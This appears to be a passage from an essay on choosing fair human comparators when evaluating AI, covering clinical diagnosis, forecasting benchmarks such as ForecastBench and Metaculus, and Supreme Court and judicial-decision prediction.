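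In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution for a related reason. Experts in health care quality traditionally look at the structure of care (such as staff and equipment), its process (what is done for the patient) and its outcomes, but the five tasks mostly concern process. An AI could order every recommended test and still leave patients no healthier, for instance because nobody helped them get to the appointments.

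Whyte's other arguments against the essay are weaker. Whyte asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room, but emergency rooms have doctors, and much of the case for autonomous AI concerns patients who can't easily see one. Whyte also said performing a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine. Emanuel and Khosla could accept that and still be right about the five tasks. According to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), the AMA's framework for doctors' role also makes doctors responsible for balancing risks against each patient's preferences and goals. Tests of diagnostic accuracy don't measure how well either doctors or AI do that.

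### When the comparison doctors use AI too

The doctors available to patients can increasingly consult an AI. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that most doctors now use AI at work, often daily. In an AMA survey from March 2026, 39% of the doctors who used AI used it to summarise research or standards of care, 30% to create treatment plans and 17% to help with diagnoses. In March, an unaided doctor was therefore still fairly representative of most doctors making a diagnosis, but less representative of doctors looking up the latest research.

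As more doctors use AI, unaided doctors will become unrepresentative of normal practice. Suppose a hospital's doctors are right 60% of the time alone and 72% with the AI they already have. A new AI that scores 70% would beat the unaided doctors by 10 points, but patients would be worse off if it replaced the doctors and their current tool. If doctors also lose skills by relying on AI, as Emanuel and Khosla expect, they could score lower when tested without it than they did before they started using it.

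Letting the doctors use AI creates a different problem, because their answers are no longer independent of the system under test. If a doctor is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, the doctor will score 70% by copying the AI on a random half of the cases. This halves the gap between them without improving the doctor's own judgment. A doctor who copies every answer will tie with the AI, and an evaluator could mistake the tie for proof that the AI has reached human level.

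Copying does more damage if the same doctors also supply the reference standard, because it brings back incorporation bias. If the AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the doctor on 90%, with independent mistakes, they agree on 74% of the questions. If the doctor instead copies the AI's answer on a random fifth of the questions, agreement rises to 79%, which raises the AI's score even though the AI is no more accurate.

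The model behind a tested product can influence doctors who never use that product. MAI-DxO runs on GPT-5, so a doctor at Beth Israel who asks ChatGPT about a patient could be consulting the same model or a closely related one. The doctor and MAI-DxO may then agree because they share a mistake. Researchers could reduce this problem by having doctors record a first opinion before they consult any AI, and by noting which model the doctors use afterwards.

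A larger study could randomly assign doctors to work without AI, with their usual tools or with the system under test, and run that system alone on the same cases. The unaided group would show how well doctors do on their own, and the group with their usual tools would represent the care that patients now get. Scores in that second group will probably rise as the tools improve. If regulators adopt the FDA discussion paper's idea of comparing a device with a median clinician in practice, they will need to say whether that clinician uses AI. They will also need to update the comparison as practice changes, so that a device tested in 2028 isn't judged against how doctors performed in 2025.

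## Forecasting: events settle the answer, but the human comparator stays in dispute

If an AI puts the chance of an interest-rate cut in September at 80%, the central bank's decision provides the answer for scoring that forecast. No panel has to agree on the answer, and a bias all the forecasters share will show up in their scores. Disputes about forecasting AI are therefore mostly about which human baseline to use.

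### Five human comparators

A company that needs this forecast could survey the public or hire one *superforecaster*, a person selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. It could poll several superforecasters separately and take the median, or pay a team of them to confer and revise their forecast as news arrives. It could also check the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a chance of about 80%.

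| Comparator | What an AI shows by beating it |
|---|---|
| Median of a public survey | It forecasts better than ordinary people do collectively |
| One superforecaster | It could replace one skilled person |
| Median of superforecasters who work separately | It could replace a survey of skilled people |
| Team that confers and updates | It could replace the best human service a client can buy |
| Market price | It improves on a figure that anyone can look up |

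A group's combined forecast is harder to beat than its members' forecasts are on average. Suppose three superforecasters give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.117, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The squared error of the average forecast always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, here 0.027, so averaging improves the score unless all the members agree. Using the median usually helps too, but it isn't guaranteed to.

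### How ForecastBench compares today's AI with people from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the most widely used academic test of AI forecasting. Each round has 250 "dataset questions", which the institute generates from data series such as share prices, and 250 "market questions", which it takes from forecasting platforms. AI systems have answered new rounds ever since the test began, but superforecasters have answered only one. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous writer, reports that 39 of them each forecast once, on 21 July 2024. On average, about eight answered each question, and the institute uses the median of their forecasts.

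A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that its comparison sets a single AI against a crowd. The objection is fair for a model that answers once, but it applies less to the leading systems, many of which combine several forecasts of their own.

Because people and AI systems answered different questions, the institute has to adjust for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

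adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty from how well all the forecasters did. For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so forecasters gain only by being more accurate than the market.

By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The superforecasters' Brier score on them was 0.0830, which beat the market's 0.1003 by 0.0173. Today's questions are easier, with an average market error of 0.0769. An AI that scored 0.070 on them would have a better raw score than the superforecasters, but it would rank below them because it would beat the market by only 0.007.

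The leaderboard converts adjusted scores to a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √score), on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The superforecasters' adjusted score is 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6. The same forecasts earned 80.3 in April, and the index fell only because the average question became harder. Changes in average difficulty also make percentage comparisons unreliable. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calculated that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would make it about 33% larger.

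The adjustment assumes that a lead of 0.0173 over the market was as hard to achieve in 2024 as it is now. If traders have since started using AI and prices have become more accurate, the old score overstates how far the superforecasters would beat the market today. But superforecasters can use AI too, and may also have improved. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters happened to get a favourable mix of easy and hard questions, and found that correcting for this would raise their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

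### The parity finding and Good Judgment's reply

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

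A high p-value from a small sample does not prove equality. The institute said that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that rankings could shift as more questions resolved. The human data are especially limited. The overall score weights market and dataset questions equally, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

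Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It first objected that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a snapshot of human performance from 2024. The institute had already conceded this and had said that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The snapshot's age makes the result uncertain, but it isn't evidence that superforecasters would do better today. Good Judgment added that it had not found AI equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, but called that sample small.

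The objection about teamwork is stronger. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone, answered many questions under time pressure and hardly updated their forecasts. For a basic job, Good Judgment assigns at least 16 superforecasters to each question, combines their views in a structured way, has "red teams" look for flaws, and updates the forecasts as news arrives. The company points to randomised trials in which teams of forecasters beat individuals. The institute's July post does not address this point. Its result can support the claim that AI matches a survey of superforecasters, but not the claim that AI matches the service Good Judgment sells.

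Good Judgment also objects that dataset questions suit AI, which can quickly look up long data series, and that some market questions resemble them, such as one asking whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, which is partly why it drew attention to the market questions, and it planned to update the dataset questions in fall 2026. An advantage on such questions is still useful, because companies need forecasts of prices and temperatures. The main problem is that superforecasters are an odd comparator for them. As Good Judgment notes, nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month, because weather models already do that.

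AI developers also get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in one of the institute's surveys who expected some AI to pass the human score by chance if enough AIs tried. If 20 independent systems were each exactly as good as the superforecasters, at least one would almost certainly rank above them. The first time an AI leads a ranking is therefore weaker evidence than a result that several systems repeat on new questions.

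The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but had apparently published no results from it by early December. New forecasts would remove the problem of old forecasts, but the objection about teamwork would remain if the superforecasters again worked alone.

### Does the AI only copy the market?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and an AI can earn a decent score by repeating it. The institute had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had checked whether the top systems were also repeating market prices.

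Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by only copying the market price. On 11 August, submitting the price in the prompt, which is ten days old when forecasts are due, would have earned an index of about 70.9, and submitting the latest price would have earned 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so neither reached its score by copying alone. Both may still have started from the price. The superforecasters saw it too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

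Dominus tested 527 forecasters on the leaderboard and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, so they would have done better by copying its price. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 when they weren't given the market price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 when they were. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still.

Considered separately, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), but neither result remains significant after a correction for testing 527 forecasters. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it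 had scored well, partly on the same questions.

Good Judgment's best evidence for human skill beyond the market comes from a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It says an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers in its written reasoning. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters were at 100% and the market's estimate was in the low 90s, which gave superforecasters an advantage of less than 0.01 in Brier score on that question. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled rate meetings a year, so there are too few such questions to establish much. A forecaster who says 100% also gets the worst possible score when wrong.

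### Metaculus's live contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions, so it doesn't have to compare bots with an old snapshot of human forecasts. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest in early 2026 in which ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on the platform, answered 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions. The professionals had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

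This setup partly answers Good Judgment's objection about teamwork, though three days is little time to update forecasts. All the questions resolved within months, so the contest provides little evidence about longer-range forecasts.

Metaculus compared the professionals with a team of ten bots. To choose the bots, it ranked them on questions that the professionals did not answer, which kept it from picking bots that had merely been lucky on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score on a question was

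100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability),

using the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 50% and the bots 45%, the bots scored −10.5.

The bot team averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for summer 2026. That difference is tiny, equivalent to the bots giving 49.9% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 50%. Good Judgment's remark in July that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin" fits the 2025 contests but neither contest in 2026.

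The summer p-value was 0.935, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6.6 points in the professionals' favour to 6.1 points in the bots' favour. If the professionals gave an outcome 50%, bots at the two ends of that range would have given it about 47% and 53%.

The same summer contest supports several different headlines:

| Units compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten professionals and the top ten bots, as teams | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points, no clear difference |
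| Ten professionals and all 274 bots, as teams | Professionals ahead by 12.08 points |
| Best professional and best bot | Professional ahead |
| Each professional and the best bot | Four professionals ahead, six behind |

A company would therefore, more likely than not, have got better forecasts from the best bot than from one of these professionals picked at random. But it could not have known in advance which bot would finish first, and the best score among 274 is partly luck. The fair test is to choose the bot by its performance on earlier questions, as Metaculus did for its team.

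The comparison with all 274 bots is unfair in the opposite direction, because Metaculus selected the professionals for their skill but lets anyone enter a bot. Everyone who forecasts on the site would be a closer human counterpart to the 274 bots.

The scoring method matters as well as the choice of forecasters. In spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were larger. If the professionals had won 63 questions by 10 points each, the bots would have needed to win the other 36 by 14 points each to produce the same average gap. A client who makes one very costly decision may care more about the large misses than about the number of wins.

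An AI's rank among people also depends on who counts as a participant. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet that ranked 33rd of 1,130 people in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group. All 32 people who beat it must therefore have been in that group. Many of the others may have ranked lower simply because they answered few questions.

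Stronger bots have since done better against committed forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public.

### Medians, means and larger crowds

Once an evaluator has chosen a group of people, the method of combining their forecasts can still change the result. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater on the 498 ForecastBench questions that the public and superforecasters had answered in 2024. They report Brier scores for both the median and the mean forecast:

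| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1110 | 0.1123 |
| General public | 0.1450 | 0.1586 |

The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076, slightly better than both the median and the mean forecast of superforecasters, though the lead was not statistically significant. The choice between median and mean made little difference for this system, but an AI that scored 0.150 would beat the public's mean forecast and lose to its median.

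The mean probably does worse for the public because a few people give extreme answers. If five people give 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 70% to an event that does not happen, their mean forecast is 20% and scores 0.04. The median is 10% and scores 0.01. Superforecasters rarely give such answers, so their mean and median are nearly the same. Alur and colleagues prefer the median for a similar reason. They argue that if individual errors are symmetric around the true forecast, the median is unbiased but the mean is not.

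The AIA Forecaster may also have had an advantage over people forecasting in 2024, because it made its forecasts after many of the events had happened. It was instructed to use only earlier information, but Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of its search results revealed something from after the cutoff. Live contests like Metaculus's do not have this problem.

Adding forecasters helps only up to a point. In the Metaculus spring contest, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. With more than ten bots, the team's score began to fall. Taking the median of the bots' forecasts protects a team from a few extreme answers, but not from a majority of weak bots that all miss the same news.

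### Why AI can match a crowd and lose to a market

Studies that compare AI with ordinary crowds often find it competitive, while studies that compare it with market prices are less favourable. Much of the difference comes from what information each comparator reflects and when. A survey or tournament crowd usually forecasts by a fixed date, whereas a market price keeps changing as traders learn more. A trader with good information can also move the price on their own.

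The release of xAI's model Grok 4 shows how a gap of just two days can make a comparison between an AI and a market unfair. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the model would come out just after 4 July, and the market-implied chance of a release by the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%. An AI that forecast on 26 June would look worse than the market price from 28 June, even if it had reasoned perfectly from what anyone could know at the time.

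In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold. On the main set of 208 questions, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, while the final market price scored 0.098. To make the timing fairer, Douven also used the price on the date when a model's training data ended. The models' average error was still about twice that of the market price on the latest of those dates.

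Douven contrasts this with an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from a tournament crowd of 925 people. That study had only 31 questions, too few to rule out a substantial difference. It also compared the models with tournament forecasts, not with a price that had absorbed news right up to the outcome.

Douven concludes that a gap in collective information remains after matching the dates. This is weak evidence about current forecasting systems, because the models could not search the internet. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended, so that none of them could have memorised the answers, their average forecast scored 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to everything. The study shows that recalling old information is a poor way to compete with traders, but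 it did not test an AI that reads the news.

The AIA Forecaster does read the news, and its results differ between markets:

| Forecaster | 76 ForecastBench market questions | 1,610 questions from a busier market |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.0965 | 0.1106 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.0740 | not tested |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.0753 | 0.1258 |

It beat the market price on the first set and lost to it on the second. Alur and colleagues limited the second set to markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded, so more people had probably corrected any obvious mistakes in the price. A claim of "better than the market" therefore needs to include the name of the market and the date of the price.

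The first result also depended partly on seeing the market price. Without it, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085, still ahead of the market but clearly behind the superforecasters, who had seen the price. That score is the relevant one for an evaluator who wants to know how the AI would do on questions that have no market.

An AI that forecasts less accurately than the market can still be useful. On the busier market, a combination of the AI's forecast and the price was more accurate than the price alone. If the price is 60% and the AI's forecast is 90%, their average of 75% is more accurate than the price when the event happens and less accurate when it doesn't. Combining them therefore helps over many questions only if the AI's forecasts contain information that the price leaves out. For a company that can already see the price, testing whether adding the AI's forecast improves accuracy is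 more useful than testing whether the AI beats the market alone.

### Questions that no event will settle soon

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, and that researchers next need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. Conditional questions are one example, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats win, we can observe whether the market crashes, but not whether it would have crashed had they lost. Evaluators of bail decisions have the same problem, because they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

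Other questions will resolve too late to help choose a baseline. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on particular risks forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions that have since resolved. Yet the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

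The near-term results give an evaluator no good reason to prefer either group as the baseline for the long-run question, but they also don't show that the two groups are equally good at judging extinction risk. Following the news and knowing how often similar things have happened help people predict events a year or two ahead, but neither helps much with an event that has never happened.

Even waiting until 2100 would settle little. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be there to score the forecasts. If it does, the superforecasters' 1% forecast of extinction will have a Brier score of 0.0001, and a 6% forecast will have 0.0036. Survival is only 0.99 / 0.94 = 1.05 times as likely if the 1% forecast is right as it is if the 6% forecast is right. It would take about 58 independent questions like this, all with the same outcome, to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1.

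An evaluator can instead look for earlier events to which the two groups assign different probabilities. Suppose domain experts give a 30% chance to some dangerous AI capability appearing by 2028, and superforecasters give 5%. The outcome would favour one group's view of AI progress, but it would help with the question of extinction only if both groups had agreed beforehand how much the capability would change the risk. Without such an agreement, AI forecasts of 1% and 6% for extinction each match one group of forecasters, and the two groups have equally good records.

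## Law: predicting what judges will do and judging whether a decision is right

If the US Supreme Court reverses a lower court's ruling by five votes to four, an AI's prediction of a reversal is correct, because the AI was trying to predict the ruling. But the vote doesn't settle whether the Court *should* have reversed. Four justices read the same briefs and thought it should not, and a later Court may agree with them.

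Predicting what a judge will do and judging whether a decision is right are both called legal prediction, but they need different baselines. A forecast is checked against the actual ruling, and the natural comparison is with lawyers who forecast the same cases. A client deciding whether to appeal needs this kind of evidence. A court considering whether to let an AI decide small claims needs to know whether the AI's decisions would be good. For that purpose, past rulings are only the opinions of some experts, and other experts may have good reasons to reject them.

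### The Supreme Court Forecasting Project

The best-known contest between lawyers and a statistical model covered the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. Before oral argument in each case, Ruger, Kim and colleagues collected predictions from the lawyers and the model (*The supreme court forecasting project*). The same team gives the details in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004).

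The model learned from the 628 cases the same nine justices had already decided. It used six features of each new case, including the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the kinds of parties and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. A decision tree, a short series of questions about these features, predicted whether a justice would vote to affirm or reverse.

The method was crude. When the model predicted a divided Court, it also predicted that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would vote to reverse any liberal ruling. It therefore predicted that she would vote to reverse in two affirmative action cases, one about law school admissions and the other about undergraduate admissions. She did so only in the undergraduate case.

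Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They predicted the outcomes of cases in their own fields, could read whatever they liked and did not confer with other experts assigned the same case.

| 2002 term | Outcomes right | Individual votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Legal experts | 59.1% | 67.9% |

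The experts could match the model on votes and still do worse on outcomes because one justice's vote can decide a close case. In a 5–4 case, a forecaster who misjudges only the deciding justice gets eight votes right but the outcome wrong, while one who expects all nine justices to support the winning side gets only five votes right but the outcome correct. O'Connor was often the deciding justice, and the experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's and much less accurately than the model did.

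The 59.1% figure comes from scoring each expert separately. When Martin and colleagues instead scored the majority view on each case, the majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, and the experts were evenly split in the other 7. If the tied cases had been predicted correctly about as often as the others, the majority would have been right in 64.7% of cases, and the model's lead would no longer have been statistically significant (p = 0.26). The project is therefore good evidence that the model beat a typical expert that term, but only weak evidence that it beat the experts' combined view.

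The experts did better than the model on technical questions about the courts' own powers. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, which depended on the wording of a statute, all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

### The rule of always predicting reversal

The Supreme Court chooses its cases and tends to pick ones in which the justices suspect that the lower court was wrong. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the side asking the Court to overturn a ruling has historically won at least 66% of the time. Someone who always predicts reversal can therefore be right in about two-thirds of cases without studying them. At that rate, the rule would have been more accurate than the individual experts in 2002 and would have predicted about six fewer of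 the 68 cases correctly than the model did.

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) describes a model that combined many decision trees and updated them as it moved forward in time. Over two centuries of cases, it correctly predicted about 70% of 28,000 case outcomes and 72% of 240,000 votes. For more than a century, it clearly beat the simple rule of always predicting that the Court would reverse. But Blackman (2016), in *Updated paper a general approach for predicting the behavior*, acknowledged that its performance against that rule had slipped under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. The long-run average doesn't show this decline, which occurred in the years that matter most to a lawyer today.

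### Language models on recent terms

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model, Llama 3.1, on briefs, lower-court rulings and oral arguments from the 2010 to 2023 terms. The test was the 2024 term:

| 2024 term | Outcomes right | Individual votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 73% | 65% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, using facts known at oral argument | 73% | 68% |
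| Human crowd | 76% | about 80% |
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |

The crowd came from FantasySCOTUS, a website where people predict the Court's votes. Its members could read commentary and make their predictions as late as just before each ruling, while the model had to make its predictions by the end of oral argument. The model still predicted more outcomes correctly, but the term had fewer than 60 cases, so its lead was only three or four cases over the crowd and about five over the rule of always predicting reversal. A 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from roughly 70% to 90%, which includes the accuracy of both the crowd and the rule.

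The individual votes provide more data. Stiglitz reports a Brier score of 0.17 for the model's predictions of votes, compared with 0.35 for predicting reversal every time with complete certainty. That baseline is too weak, because no forecaster should be completely certain. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score 0.23, which is still worse than the model but much closer to it.

General-purpose chatbots, without such training, have had mixed results. Stiglitz cites work by Haim and colleagues in which chatbots correctly predicted 76% to 82% of outcomes in the 2023 term, slightly below that term's human crowd. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. They concluded that the usual scores overstated the models' ability, because much of the models' accuracy on votes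 came from patterns in which justices usually vote together.

The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a similar result for the 2024 term. A popular AI model given the briefs predicted unanimous rulings in 21% of cases, but the justices were unanimous in 42%.

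Ideological splits can make a ruling easier to predict. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court issues many of its most controversial rulings. A lawyer could be very confident about which side will win such a case without knowing which side is right.

### When the outcome leaks into the test

An AI tested on past cases may already have information about their outcomes, and telling it to ignore that information may not help. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), researchers asked a model to forecast an appeals court's ruling as if the date were 29 December 2017. The model supported its forecast with five claims, all of which described the court's later decision. A second program then checked each claim's date and had the model replace any from after the cutoff.

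The description of a case can also reveal the outcome. Judges often write up the facts after deciding, and they may emphasise the ones that support their decision. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) tested this with judgments from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A model given only the wording that hinted at the outcome, 4% of the available features, predicted outcomes almost as well as models that used the full text. Models could still perform reasonably well without that wording, so researchers can use published judgments for such tests if they remove it first.

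Stiglitz avoided the most obvious leaks. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the test term began, and the model's inputs came from documents that existed by the end of oral argument. But other language models extracted the legal features from those documents, and if their training data included news of the rulings, their descriptions could have hinted at the outcomes.

The safest method is to publish predictions before the court rules, as the 2002 project did. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) tested three legal AI products this way on one pending case, *Chatrie v. United States*, about police use of phone-location records. After oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow the practice. According to Feldman, the Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Constitution.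 One case can't show how accurate an AI is, but repeating the test for a whole term would give a fair comparison with lawyers and with the always-reverse rule.

### Two experiments with federal judges

Later events cannot show whether a judge's ruling was right. So Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave AI models invented cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges.

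*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 judges had decided. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Someone who cared only about the law would respond to precedent and ignore the portrayal of the defendant.

OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent more than sympathy, as did law students who had taken part in the same experiment, whereas sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but it still followed precedent.

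With only 31 judges, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of precedent. If each judge saw one version, about half had a lower-court decision that followed precedent and half had one that did not. The margin of error on the difference between two groups this small can be as large as 35 percentage points, so the true effect may be a good deal larger than the measured one.

The second experiment compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and has an accident that injures the friend. The judge has to decide which state's law applies. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule gives a fixed answer, such as using the law of the state where the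 accident happened. A standard requires more judgment, such as using the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. The correct answer is harder to dispute under a rule than under a standard, where a high score may partly reflect agreement with the researchers about how to weigh each state's connections.

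An AI that follows the law perfectly could be almost useless for predicting what these judges would do. If GPT-5 always gives the legally correct answer and judges give it 52% of the time, GPT-5's answer will match a randomly chosen judge's decision only 52% of the time. A coin toss between the two states would match it 50% of the time.

### Did the judges make mistakes?

The simplest explanation is that the judges made mistakes. People who go to court expect judges to apply the law as it stands, and an injured passenger's likeability has no obvious bearing on which state's law applies. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, reports that the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally got the law or the facts wrong, and getting the facts wrong is a mistake under any theory of judging.

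But judges may also have good reasons to depart from a rule, for example when following it would leave a badly injured person with nothing. In the lecture, Posner argued that judgment, experience and social context, as well as rules, have always shaped judges' decisions. AI learns mostly from published opinions, which contain only what Posner calls the "official story" of how judges decide.

The judges' score of 52% doesn't show which explanation is right. Suppose every judge chose whichever state's law would compensate the passenger, and this was legally correct in half of the versions. The judges would all be following the same principle but would score 50%, the same as if they had tossed coins. An evaluator can distinguish principle from noise by checking whether the departures from the law mostly favour the same side. If they favour each side about equally, they look more like noise.

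Even if the defendant's portrayal sways judges in a consistent direction, that could be a shared bias. Researchers could test this by showing the judges both versions of the war crimes case side by side and asking whether the portrayal should change the result. If most judges said no, its influence would be an error by their own standards. If most said yes and could explain why, an evaluator would have a much better reason to treat that influence as part of good judging.

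### Does it matter that the AI resembles students?

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the first experiment, Posner and Saran treat GPT-4o's resemblance to students as a limitation. (The chatbot Claude drafted the summary, and they edited it.) They argue that if experienced judges are generally better at the job than students, an AI that decides like a student probably lacks something that judges have learned. Posner made the same point in the lecture by asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

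Most people would say no, but that doesn't show that the students were wrong about this case. Judges may be better than students at running a trial, questioning lawyers or deciding whether a witness is lying, none of which the experiment tested. They could still be worse at ignoring an irrelevant fact about the defendant. The argument works only if departing from precedent is part of what makes judges better, which is the point in dispute.

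The resemblance still weakly supports Posner and Saran's view. Judges have seen what happens when courts apply rules to real people, and students mostly have not. If long-serving judges departed from precedent more than new ones, experience would be a likely cause. But that experience might have taught them when a rule does harm, or made them careless about rules.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar contrast in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared three AI models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

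These results suggest that how strictly an AI follows rules depends partly on its instructions. A court that used such a system would choose between law and justice when it wrote the prompt, before any case arrived. The models also varied much less than people from one decision to the next. This consistency is usually good, but if the instruction is wrong, the AI will make the same mistake in every case.

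Posner would keep human judges even for cases so close that either result is defensible, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His view is about who should have the authority to decide, so comparing scores cannot confirm or refute it.

### Law professors who preferred the AI's answers

Researchers can also ask experts which of two answers is better, without deciding in advance what the right answer is. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) did this in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* with 16 professors who teach contract law from the same textbook at 14 US law schools. The professors wrote questions that students might ask after class, and the team chose 40, divided equally among questions about a particular case or statute, legal doctrine, how the law applies to invented facts, and policy.

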